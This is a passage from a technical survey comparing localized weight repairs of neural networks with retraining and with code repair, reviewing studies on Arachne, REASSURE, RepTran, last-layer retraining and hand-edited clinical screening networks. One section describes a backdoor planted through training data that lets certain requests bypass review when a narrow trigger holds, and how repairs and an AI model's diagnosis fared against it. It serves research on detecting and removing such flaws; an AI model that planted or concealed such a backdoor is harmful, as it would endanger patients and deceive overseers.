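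The developer also has to know the right condition. The three inputs in the table fit both "x₂ is below 5" and "x₁ is below 4.5". To choose between these rules, the developer would need more examples or a written requirement, as in the program repairs that Yu and colleagues studied.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* presents REASSURE, a general way to build such a condition into a network. Like PRDNN, it uses the regions where a network's output is linear. REASSURE finds the region that contains the failing input and computes the smallest correction that makes every output in the region acceptable. It then adds neurons that apply the correction inside the region and switch it off a short distance outside.

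In the paper's example, a network's output should stay between 0 and 2, but the input (0.9, 0.9) produces 2.6. The correction subtracts half of each input value, which lowers the output to 1.7. Without the switch, the same correction would change the output for (0, 0.4) from 0 to −0.2, which is below the allowed range.

REASSURE also corrects unseen failures in the same region. In a large network, however, each region may cover only a small range of inputs, so the patch could behave much like the code that applies only to (2, 3). Some repairs of clinical networks use a dedicated detector for the failing cases, which is a broader condition.

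### Few changed weights can mean many changed answers

Changing a single weight can change a network's output for many inputs. When Sohn and colleagues damaged single weights to test Arachne's localization, an average of 0.61% of CIFAR-10 test images and 4.94% of road-sign test images (about 620 of 12,630) received a different label. They chose influential weights and added noise until some labels changed, so changing a typical weight would have less effect.

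Language models provide more extreme cases. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two of the 1.28 billion weights in OLMo-1B to zero. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13 to 47,951, and its accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral-7B, removing a single weight had a similar effect.

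Yet zeroing two very large weights in each of five other models changed almost nothing. Earlier research had found the critical weights by looking for spikes in a model's internal activity, whereas Subramanian and colleagues chose the harmless ones by size. The other models may therefore have critical weights that this method missed. Either way, neither the number of changed weights nor their size shows how much a patch will affect a model's behavior.

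An influential weight is also not necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of the weights they ranked as most important in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in one type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%. The random selection was run only once, but the result is a reason not to choose weights for repair simply because they strongly affect the output.

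For code, Purushothaman and Perry used a system's history of changes and defects to estimate that a one-line change had less than a 4% chance of introducing an error. This figure is the chance that a deliberate edit causes a recorded defect, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentages of changed labels. In the same system, nearly 40% of the changes made to fix faults led to further faults, so the low figure for one-line changes does not mean that repairs to code are usually safe.

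### Does changing anything change everything?

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE). Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, location and age. If the recorded floor areas change, retraining the model may also change the weights on location and age. Adding or removing an input, changing the learning settings, or selecting different training data can have the same effect.

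The principle is about changes to the whole learning system, so it applies more directly to retraining than to editing a weight. A localized repair avoids part of the problem by freezing the other weights, but the network's answers can still change because they depend on the changed and frozen weights together.

Sculley and colleagues also warn against correcting one model by training a second to adjust its output. The second model comes to depend on the first one's particular mistakes, so improving the first can make the combined system worse. A patch made of extra neurons could cause the same problem. If developers later retrain the original network and fix the failure there, the old patch may still adjust answers that are already correct.

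When programmers divide ordinary software into parts with clear boundaries, they can more easily change one part without affecting the others. For example, they can rewrite a function that formats dates without affecting price calculations, provided that other parts use only the function's output and that output stays the same.

Real programs do not always have such boundaries. Several functions may read and change the same stored value, and correcting one function can break the others. *Tracking Code Bug Fix Ripple Effect* notes that changes involving dependencies are especially likely to affect other code. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

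Both kinds of change can therefore have distant effects, but a programmer can often trace the effects of a code change in advance. Compilers and other tools can list which parts of a program use a function or variable, although they cannot predict every consequence of changing it. In a network, the corresponding list of connections usually includes everything in the later layers, so it gives the developer very little information.

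### The two kinds of change compared

| | Line of code | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a fault | A defect in the program that can cause unintended behaviour | Disputed, because developers expect some wrong answers |
| Specification | Tests, documentation and the programmer's intentions | Mostly examples with correct answers |
| Search space | Separate edits, some of which do not compile | Continuous values, almost all of which produce a working calculation |
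| Signal guiding the search | Test results and error messages | Changes in the loss, often with gradients |
| Reach of a change | Inputs that run the line or depend on its effects | Inputs for which the connected neurons are active |
| Can a reviewer read the patch? | Usually | Rarely, unless someone designed the network as a program |

A weight patch that improves the score is easier to find because the search space is continuous and the loss can improve even while the answer is still wrong. But a method that easily fits its examples can also fit them in the wrong way, as WARP did when its list contained only mistakes.

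A programmer reviewing the condition "x₂ is below 5" can compare it with the intended rule. A reviewer who sees a weight change from 1 to 1.6 has to test the network to learn which answers have changed. The specification therefore matters more when repairing a network, but labelled examples give the answers for particular inputs and seldom the rule behind them.

### Does a misbehaving network contain a fault?

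Sohn and colleagues use the word "repair" for convenience and leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault. They point out that people put faults into code by mistake, whereas a network's errors emerge from training and its developers expect them. In the later version of the paper, they add that some network faults do resemble coding errors, such as choosing the wrong type of layer, but Arachne does not target those.

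Software engineers distinguish a failure, which is wrong behaviour, from the fault that causes it. In the triangle function, the wrong answer was the failure and the condition on line six was the fault. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) cites a standard definition of a fault as a static defect in the software. It adds that one wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because a statistical model cannot guarantee perfect accuracy.

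The road-sign classifier that Sohn and colleagues repaired was right on 97.4% of its test images. A developer might accept an error rate of about 2.6% without accepting that the mistakes may be concentrated on stop signs. A requirement such as "recognize at least 99% of stop signs" would make that pattern a failure even if the overall accuracy were acceptable.

Such a requirement still would not identify a fault inside the network. The comparison of RepTran with a variant of Arachne suggested that changing quite different weights can work about equally well, so there is little reason to call one set of weights the cause.

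Faults in code can be hard to locate too. Rodríguez-Pérez, Germán and Gonzalez-Barahona found that the lines a developer changes to fix a bug are not always the ones that introduced it. Some bugs aren't caused by any change to the source code. For example, a program may stop working because an outside service starts sending dates in a different format. A bug can also have several valid repairs. GenProg, for instance, fixed the nullhttpd server in a different place than the server's developers did.

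For repair, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a network meets a stated requirement than whether it contains a fault.

### Are weights like a compiled program?

Programmers usually write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Training a neural network looks similar if the training data and training code count as the source, the training process as the compiler and the weights as the machine instructions. A programmer who finds a bug would normally correct the source and compile it again, because editing the machine instructions would leave the bug in the source.

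The comparison is useful when the source contains an identifiable flaw. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that badly chosen training settings or unrepresentative data can make a network misbehave even when its code has no bugs. If the labels in a dataset are wrong, a weight patch may correct the current network, but the next network trained on those labels could make the same mistakes.

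Sohn and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a gender classifier. Its dataset had about ten images of men for every three of women, and the network correctly classified 98.2% of test images of men but only 86.8% of those of women. Arachne raised the accuracy for women to 88.8% without new data, but most of the gap remained and the dataset was still imbalanced.

A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, so correct source produces a correct program. Training has no such guarantee. A network can still make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs even if its data are accurate and its training code has no bugs. A developer can add data that represent those inputs better, but there may be no particular error in the data or code to correct.

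A weight is also much harder to trace to its source than a machine instruction. A debugger can often show which line of source code produced an instruction, but a training image does not correspond to a particular weight. Removing one mislabelled image and retraining may change every weight slightly.

Some networks behave like compiled programs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a network that GPT-6 Astra had written to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each independently translated the network into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A person could review a patch to this network by comparing the Python programs from before and after the change.

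This worked because Astra had designed a simple strategy and encoded it in the weights. There is no equally simple strategy for recognizing handwritten digits. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for that task without training, the results averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. The easiest networks to read may therefore be those that could have been written as ordinary programs.

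Knowing a network's source program also helps with debugging. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) programs a network directly, then uses knowledge of what the program was supposed to do to debug the network in a new way.

For trained networks, the procedure that computes a patch may be easier to review than the patch. *WeightCode* (2026) keeps the program that measures a network, selects the parts to change and calculates their new values. Copying the numerical changes to another network may not work, since two independently trained networks can perform the same function with different weights. Running the program on the second network calculates a new patch for it. A reviewer can check the program's logic, but still has to test the patched network.

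### Repairing the training program

Another group of tools edits the training program's source code to change its settings or design. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* compared several of them on 30 faulty programs. In 21, the researchers had introduced the fault, for example by setting the wrong learning rate or loss function. The other nine came from Stack Overflow questions.

AutoTrainer monitors training for known symptoms, such as gradients that shrink almost to zero, and tries standard remedies. HEBO and BOHB train networks with different combinations of settings to find better ones. The study also included random search and three older GPT models. The search methods could use 20 times the original training time. For each method, the table shows how many programs it significantly improved and its median improvement as a proportion of the known fix's improvement.

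| Method | Programs improved | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28 of 30 | 100% |
| HEBO | 19 of 30 | 55% |
| BOHB | 19 of 30 | 45% |
| Random search | 17 of 30 | 55% |
| AutoTrainer | 10 of the 21 it could handle | 18% |

GPT-4 apparently recommended settings that suit the task, much as a programmer might replace a faulty function with a standard version. The prompt gave it the task and the code and asked for good settings, without revealing the faulty ones. After its repairs, average accuracy was 81% for each of the seven faults in a news classifier. These results do not show that it diagnosed the faults. Such repairs are useful, but they may work less well for an unusual task with no standard solution.

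Faults in training programs also have many possible fixes, so working on the source code instead of the weights does not give a fault a unique location. In a separate search, the researchers found an average of 69 alternatives that worked at least as well as the known fix for each artificial fault, and 28 for each real one. When they counted these alternatives as correct, the average share of faulty settings that the tool DeepFD identified rose from 31% to 61%.

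It also does not make the patches small. Random search, HEBO and BOHB typically changed 80% to 90% of the settings, although fixes with fewer changes existed. GenProg could discard unnecessary edits by rerunning the tests, but here every check requires training a network, and the result varies between training runs. To allow for this variation, the researchers trained each candidate ten times when looking for alternative fixes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* identifies removing unnecessary changes as an unexplored problem for these tools.

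Retraining is not always practical when a failure is urgent. Sohn and colleagues present Arachne as a complement to training for such situations and compare its patches to "hot fixes", which programmers apply quickly to software already in use. A developer who later retrains the network should include the failing cases in the new data and test them again, because the new weights will not contain the old patch.

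## Do localized repairs generalize better than retraining?

A quick patch is worth keeping only if it also corrects failures the developer has not yet seen. Localized repair does this better than retraining in some tests and worse in others. It tends to do better when examples of the failure are scarce and the frozen part of the network already computes the information needed for the right answer. Its advantage shrinks as labelled data become plentiful. In many published comparisons, one method had more data, more attempts or better information than the other.

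### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) distinguishes how well a repair generalizes from how efficient it is, meaning how few examples of the failure it needs. To compare localized repair with retraining on either measure, researchers should start from the same trained network and give both methods:

- the same failing examples
- the same other data, especially correct inputs that show which behaviour to preserve
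- the same tuning effort, counted as the number of learning rates, layers and candidate patches tried
- the same held-out test, with both unseen cases of the failure and ordinary inputs.

*AIREPAIR* (2022) presents a platform that runs different repair methods on the same network, and compares five of them on 11 types of network and four datasets. The platform gives every method the same starting point, but researchers still have to match the data and tuning across methods.

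Small differences in procedure can affect the result. When Sotoudeh and Thakur evaluated PRDNN, they compared it with fine-tuning all the weights and with fine-tuning a single layer. The single-layer version penalized large changes, set aside a quarter of the repair set and stopped when accuracy on that quarter began to fall. The whole-network version had none of these safeguards, so any difference between the two could come from the safeguards rather than from freezing the other layers. Arachne's lead over Apricot is also hard to interpret because Sohn and colleagues shortened Apricot's training. IRepair's lead over whole-model training has a similar problem because IRepair used a much higher learning rate than the whole-model training did.

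A fair comparison also requires both methods to have the same goal. When Tokui and colleagues counted every corrected mistake, retraining from scratch generally repaired more than NeuRecover. They attribute this to retraining being free to correct whichever mistakes were easiest. When the only goal was to correct misclassified cats, however, retraining broke far more correct answers than NeuRecover did.

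### Why changing fewer weights might help

A few failures provide little information about what a network should do on other inputs. In *PatchNAS*, Fang, Li and colleagues describe two ways that fine-tuning on them can go wrong. The network keeps making the mistake if the original training data dominate, but when the failures dominate, it may learn irrelevant details of those examples. Freezing most of the weights gives the network fewer ways to fit such details.

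Freezing can also protect what the network already does well. Consider a tiny network with one hidden neuron and no activation function:

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The correct output is x₁ + x₂. The network has learned v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, because x₂ was always 0 in its training data. The developer has one failing example, (0, 1), for which the network gives 0 instead of 1.

If v is frozen, gradient descent raises b₂ to 1 and doesn't change b₁, because x₁ is 0 in this example. The network is then right for every input. If v can also change, gradient descent with small steps raises both v and b₂ until their product is 1, at about v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. This corrects the failure, but the output for (1, 0) is now 1.27 instead of 1. Adding (1, 0) to the training examples would prevent this new error, so freezing v matters only because the data are so limited.

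*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen et al., 2022) proves that this can also happen in larger two-layer networks without activation functions. In the paper's constructed cases, training only the first layer reaches zero error on the new data, while training both layers never does because there are too few training examples.

Freezing the wrong weights can make a repair impossible. If only v could change in the tiny network, no value of v would correct the output for (0, 1), because the hidden neuron outputs 0 for that input. In a larger network, a repair in the wrong place may still correct the known failures by using another feature they happen to share. It would leave the cause untouched and fail on new cases without that feature.

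PatchNAS adds a small patch network and a gate to the original network, whose weights stay unchanged. The gate predicts which inputs the original network will get wrong and sends only those through the patch network, which corrects the output of the stage that the gate flags as faulty. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier repair methods on four networks and 15 kinds of image noise. How well such a repair generalizes depends on the gate, because the patch network can't correct an unseen failure that the gate misses.

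### Eighteen flawed clinical networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested repairs on small networks whose correct behaviour is fully known. Each network screens requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. It receives eight numbers, such as the dose wanted for the tumour and the dose limit for the spinal cord, and sends the request either to automated planning or to a physicist. A request must go to the physicist if any of these conditions holds:

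- The dose wanted across the tumour region is higher than the maximum allowed there.
- Too much of the jaw lies inside the tumour region to respect the jaw's dose limit.
- The limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- The request refers to a body structure that is missing from the patient's data.

Nusrat and Nusrat planted six flaws through the training data and trained three networks with each. Four of the flaws each hid one rule. For example, every training request that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum-dose rule, so the network could learn to check only the maximum dose. It then missed every request that broke the jaw rule alone. The fifth flaw shifted the spinal-cord threshold by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The sixth was a backdoor that let requests with missing structures through when the tumour region's volume was within a narrow range.

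Claude Opus 5.5 received a written description of the rules and each network's 433 weights and biases. It had no data and could not run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, including all 15 with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold but only one of the three with a backdoor.

Claude's patches for those 16 networks removed all the targeted errors in the test requests and changed a median of three weights or biases. Fourteen of the patches broke none of the correct decisions among about 417,000 test requests. The other two, both for the shifted threshold, broke 2 and 18. Claude declared one of the two remaining backdoored networks healthy and misdiagnosed the other. Its edit to the misdiagnosed network left the backdoor in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions.

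The threshold repairs show how such a small patch can correct so many unseen failures. Suppose a neuron has a weight of w on the lowest achievable spinal-cord dose, −w on the dose limit, and a bias of b. With the scaling used in these networks, it activates when the lowest achievable dose exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w gray. If w = 1 and b = −0.27, the neuron stays inactive until the excess is greater than 2.7 gray. Changing b to 0 makes it activate for any excess, whatever the other six inputs are.

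Repairing the jaw rule took more work because the network had no check to adjust. Claude built one from a few existing neurons, making between 21 and 53 changes. On separate pilot networks with the same flaw, almost all the neurons it chose had been active on fewer than 3% of requests.

Two further tests separated the effect of the diagnosis from that of the edit. In the first, making the same number of changes, of the same size, at random places left an average error of 51% on the targeted requests, so the location mattered. In the second, Nusrat and Nusrat gave a short script the name of the broken rule, and the script wrote a detector for that rule into the least active neurons. This repaired all 18 networks but broke correct decisions in six of them, as many as 5,074 in one. So knowing the broken rule was enough for a repair, but Claude's edits were cleaner.

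A repair based on a diagnosis addresses only the flaws the diagnosis includes. All four pilot networks with the jaw flaw also had a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude did not report this second flaw in any of them.

### Fine-tuning the same clinical networks

Nusrat and Nusrat also fine-tuned all the weights of each flawed network on 200,000 requests labelled according to the rules. They ran each version five times with different random seeds.

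| Method | Networks repaired | Weights and biases changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | 16 of 18 | Median 3 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | Median 3, at most 114 |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | Median 32, at most 2,538 |

With the original schedule, fine-tuning took about three seconds and repaired even the backdoored networks in every run. It changed nearly every weight but broke only three of 417,000 decisions, which is negligible, so the repair still generalized. The main advantage of Claude's patches is that a physicist can read a change to three numbers and check it.

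Claude was given the complete rules but no examples, while fine-tuning used only examples labeled according to those rules, including the kind of request that each network got wrong. In program repair, this is like giving one method the specification and the other an enormous test suite. A developer who has found only 20 failures has neither, and the experiment does not show which method would work better in that case. As Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge, a developer who has the complete rules could also write the screening program directly.

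They also tested gradient descent on the parts of the pilot networks that Claude had edited, which contained 22 to 66 weights and biases, but this did not repair the networks. The nearly inactive neurons learned nothing, probably because their gradients were close to zero. With active neurons, the best run caught 78% of the requests that broke only the jaw rule, and training changed between 128 and 1,952 of the other decisions. Fine-tuning all the weights for long enough caught at least 99.85% of these requests and changed at most four other decisions. Gradient descent had also failed on the weights that Arachne selected, so it may work poorly on weights that are well suited to direct edits.

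Some of Claude's patches failed because of the network's number format, not its inputs. Developers often run networks with 16-bit numbers to save time. The largest value in the standard 16-bit format is about 65,500, but Claude had written weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed, including two of the three repairs of the jaw rule in the main test. In both, the network's score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A repair of the maximum-dose rule, with weights of 50,000, fell to 78.5% accuracy. Developers should therefore test a patch in the number format that the finished system will use.

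### Training one block when the data change

Many failures break no rule that someone could state, such as when a classifier fails because a new camera produces noisier pictures. Lee and colleagues studied such cases by fine-tuning image classifiers on a small labelled set of changed images. They trained either the whole network or only one block of layers, which they call surgical fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on held-out images with the same change.

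| Change in the data | No repair | All weights | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and similar corruptions (CIFAR-10) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first block) |
| New subtypes of familiar classes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% (a middle block) |
| Reversed order of the labels (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last layer) |

Across seven datasets, training the best single block beat training all the weights by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Which block is best depends on how the data changed. Noise alters the pixels in a photo of a cat but not the cat's shape, so the early layers can undo the change and the later ones can stay as they are. Reversing the labels affects only the final step, so the earlier layers can stay as they are.

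Training the wrong part of a network can give lower accuracy than training all of it. For images of tissue from a new hospital, training only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all the weights and 87.5% for the last three layers. For satellite images from new times and regions, training only the last three layers gave the highest accuracy, 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all the weights and 36.0% for the first layer.

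Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block, so surgical fine-tuning used more runs than whole-network training. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one run. It gives each layer its own learning rate, which is higher when the layer's gradient is large compared with its weights. This method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets, by up to 1.8 points. But it can change every layer, so the result supports controlling how much each layer changes rather than freezing most of them.

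The advantage also depends on the amount of data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between training the first block and training everything narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. Lee and colleagues expect training more of the network to work better when such images are plentiful. They measured accuracy on the changed data, so their tests do not provide a break rate for the original images.

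In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block, so they knew where the fault was. When they damaged the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training all the weights and 33.7% for training only the last layer. When the damage was elsewhere, training the damaged block was at most 0.7 points better than training all the weights. When the last layer was damaged, training the block before it worked just as well as training the last layer itself.

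### Later tests of partial training

A developer would like to use the failures to choose which layers to repair. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a rule that selects three of the seven groups of layers in a small CIFAR-10 network by the size of their gradients on misclassified images. After an earlier version of the paper reported that the rule worked, Pasichnyk ran the same repair on all 35 possible choices of three groups, and the rule's choice ranked 11th. A random choice would do at least that well 31% of the time.

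The ranking still contained some information. Choices that included the top-ranked group removed a net 6.2 errors on average, while the other choices added 1.4. Training the lowest-ranked groups could add up to 20 errors. These effects are small compared with the roughly 450 to 500 errors that networks of this kind make on the 10,000 test images, and they come from one network design. The results suggest that gradients on failures can help developers avoid layers that are harmful to train, but are a poor way to find the best ones.

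Training too little of a network can also lose the benefit of its earlier training. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examined networks that replace computationally intensive physical simulations. To adapt them to new shapes, one method trained only the output layer and the layers that rescale signals inside the network, a total of 0.05% of the weights. It did no better than training a network from scratch. Freezing the original network and adding new modules equal to 5% of its size gave an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was still the best of these methods with 1,000 new samples.

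### Replacing the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a localized repair despite its name, because it changes only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applies it to networks that have learned misleading shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear on a water background and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network trained on these images relies partly on the background and often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird.

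The repair discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues judged it by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination the network classifies least accurately. The last column of the table shows Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it classifies worst.

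| Task | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relationship between two sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Training only a new last layer did about as well as training the whole network, and needed group labels for far fewer images or texts. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points because the shortcut had helped on the most common groups.

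The repair works because the network had already learned the right features. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained on the usual Waterbirds images reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 73.8% on the original backgrounds. It could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

A new last layer cannot supply a feature that the frozen layers have not learned. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label during training, the network learned too little about the photographs for this repair to work well, but the repair worked when the digit matched only 99% of the time.

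Retraining from scratch can also change what a network relies on more than a localized repair does. Image classifiers often judge by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. A localized repair, which trained a new last layer on images without natural textures, raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network from scratch on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after the localized repair and to 60.3% after retraining.

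In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit came from changing only the last layer or from the balanced data. On Waterbirds, they compared ordinary training on all the images with ordinary training on 80% of them followed by last-layer retraining on the other 20%, so both methods used the same total amount of data. Last-layer retraining generally helped only when its 20% had a better balance of groups than the rest, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Most of the gain therefore came from the data. The practical benefit of the method is that a developer needs only a small balanced dataset.

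In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that repairing a network by retraining its last layer removed only part of its reliance on a misleading feature. The network distinguished cancerous from harmless skin marks. Nearly half of the harmless training images showed a coloured sticker on the skin, but none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a sticker from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on harmless marks without a sticker from 94% to 78%. The new layer did not use some neurons that responded only to stickers. It still used others that responded to the skin mark in images without a sticker but to the sticker in images with one. Changing the last layer cannot separate two features that an earlier layer has combined in one neuron.

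### Repairing a physics measurement

The networks in Maier and Spannowsky (2026), *Post-training weight repair for simulation-based inference*, help physicists measure a coupling, the strength of an interaction involving the Higgs boson. For each particle collision, the network estimates how strongly the data favour one value of the coupling over another. The physicists add up these estimates from 1,000 collisions. If each estimate is off by 0.01 in favour of larger values, the total is off by 10, which can shift the result.

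Maier and Spannowsky searched for small weight changes that would reduce such errors. For each network, they generated 2,688 candidate patches across different layers and another 512 that changed only the two outputs describing the coupling. They tested the best candidates in simulated measurements, where the true coupling is known, and kept a patch only if the measurements became more accurate.

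All 18 networks improved on newly drawn simulated measurements. The average error fell by about 0.007, or roughly 4%. In eight networks, the selected patch changed only the two coupling outputs, so the earlier layers already contained the information needed for a better measurement. The other ten patches came from the wider search.

For comparison, Maier and Spannowsky took one further gradient-descent step on the weights of the same two outputs, choosing from seven step sizes. This reduced the error by only 0.0007, but the search had thousands of candidates. Both methods were also localized repairs, so the result does not show whether training all the weights on the additional simulated collisions would have worked as well. A search has one clear advantage here, because it can score the error of the final measurement directly, while ordinary training minimizes an average loss over individual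 collisions.

The new measurements also reused the same pool of simulated collisions. When Maier and Spannowsky resampled the pool 32 times, the average gain was positive 31 times. In the other case, only six of the 18 networks improved and the average error rose.

### When is each kind of repair likely to generalize better?

A developer who has only a few dozen failures has good reason to freeze most of the network. PRDNN's results on foggy digits are consistent with this. It did better than whole-network fine-tuning when given ten lines of examples, but worse than well-tuned whole-network fine-tuning when given 100. Fine-tuning all the weights is a strong default when the developer has thousands of representative labelled examples. It repaired every clinical network and gave the best results in the physical simulations.

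The frozen layers also need to contain the right features. A developer can check this with little compute by training a new last layer on a balanced set and testing it on held-out failures. High accuracy means the features are already there; otherwise, the developer has reason to train earlier layers or the whole network. The skin-cancer result shows why accuracy should be measured separately for each group.

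The choice of method also depends on what the developer knows about the correct answers. If a written rule can label unlimited examples, fine-tuning is quick and needs no diagnosis. If there is a rule but no realistic inputs to label, a direct edit may be the only practical repair. If the developer cannot label individual inputs but can measure the accuracy of the final result, as in the Higgs study, that measurement can guide a search over a few weights. Without a rule or representative labels, the developer cannot learn what the network should do on unseen inputs from any choice of weights.

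## Do localized repairs move the flaw elsewhere?

Localized repairs often move the flaw elsewhere, at least in part. A patch that corrects one kind of mistake can make the network wrong on other inputs. Yu and colleagues call this regression introduction when it happens in programs. The unwanted behaviour can also survive or return through parts of the network that the repair did not change, as backdoors do after pruning. Or the patch can change one answer but leave related answers unchanged, so that the network contradicts itself. Retraining and human bug fixes have side effects too, so the damage from a localized repair needs to be compared with theirs.

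### Trading dogs for cats

Sohn and colleagues used Arachne with α = 10 to repair the CIFAR-10 network that mistook cats for dogs. Its accuracy rose by 40 percentage points on cats but fell by 37 on dogs. The held-out half of the test set has about 500 images of each animal, so the network got about 200 more cats right and 185 more dogs wrong.

The network had labelled only about 104 of the held-out cats as dogs, so correcting that mistake alone cannot account for the whole gain. The patch must also have corrected cats mislabelled as other things, such as frogs. A likely explanation is that the patched network labels more images "cat" overall, which would correct many cats without making the network any better at distinguishing cats from dogs.

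On the clothing classifier, the same setting raised accuracy on shirts by 18.8 points but lowered it on T-shirts by 24.4. With α = 1, accuracy on each class changed by at most one point.

Repairing the gender classifier also reduced errors for one group of people while increasing them for another. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 18 misclassified images of women and averaged the results of 30 attempts. The error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. The starting figure of 2.7% is probably too high. Elsewhere the paper gives an accuracy of 98.2% for men, which is an error rate of 1.8% and fits better with the statement that women's error rate was eight times men's.

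By the published rates, the gap between the groups narrowed from 10.5 points to 5.9, and almost two-thirds of this came from worse results for men. Because men also appear in far more of the images, in 1,000 images with the dataset's mix of men and women, the patch would remove about 4 errors on women and add about 23 on men, or about 30 if men's error rate started at 1.8%. Accepting this loss is reasonable if the goal is a smaller gap, but for a developer who wanted the network to work better for women, the patch improved their results by only 1.7 points.

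### RepTran's repairs in counts

The table converts some of the rates that Ishimoto and colleagues report for RepTran into counts of held-out images. The counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Repair | Targeted failures corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Highest repair rate | 20 of 21 | 82 of 9,118 |
| Lowest repair rate | 4 of 25 | 104 of 8,634 |
| Lowest break rate | 8 of 9 | 35 of 8,634 |
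| Highest break rate | 12 of 13 | 492 of 8,634 |
| Average of all 18 repairs | 15 of 20 | 134 of 8,876 |

In all 18 repairs, RepTran broke about four or more correct answers for each targeted failure it corrected. On the same networks, Arachne on average corrected about 3 targeted failures and broke about 13 correct answers. RepTran corrected 12 more failures than Arachne but broke about 120 more correct answers.

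The counts leave out any corrections outside the target. Before the repair with the highest repair rate, the network made 882 mistakes, and the repair targeted only 21 of them. If the patch also corrected about 62 of the others, overall accuracy would have stayed the same. Ishimoto and colleagues do not report accuracy after the repairs.

The damage depended on the type of mistake. The average break rate was about 0.8% when the network confused one particular class with another, 1.2% when it gave one label to images of many other classes, and 2.6% when it failed to recognize members of a class. A patch can correct this last type of mistake by making the network give the missing label more often, as Arachne's patch probably did with cats. Checking which labels the broken images received would test this explanation.

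### Which correct answers break?

A small example shows why some answers are more vulnerable than others. Suppose a patch adds 0.5 to the cat score of every image:

| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Result of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 2.0 | 2.2 | Corrected |
| Cat B | 1.0 | 3.0 | Still wrong |
| Dog A | 2.0 | 2.3 | Broken |
| Dog B | 1.0 | 4.0 | Still right |

The patch changes the answers for the two images with close scores, but it does not change the confident mistake on Cat B or the confident correct answer on Dog B.

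In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023) applied the repair method Arachne to the three most frequent mistakes of each of three image classifiers, producing nine patched networks. The patches tended to break correct predictions that the original network had made with low confidence, and often failed to fix mistakes it had made with high confidence.

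They then trained simple statistical models to predict the effects of a patch from four measurements of the original network's output, including uncertainty and loss. The models were better at predicting which correct answers the patch would break (average area under the ROC curve of 0.93) than which failures it would correct (0.77).

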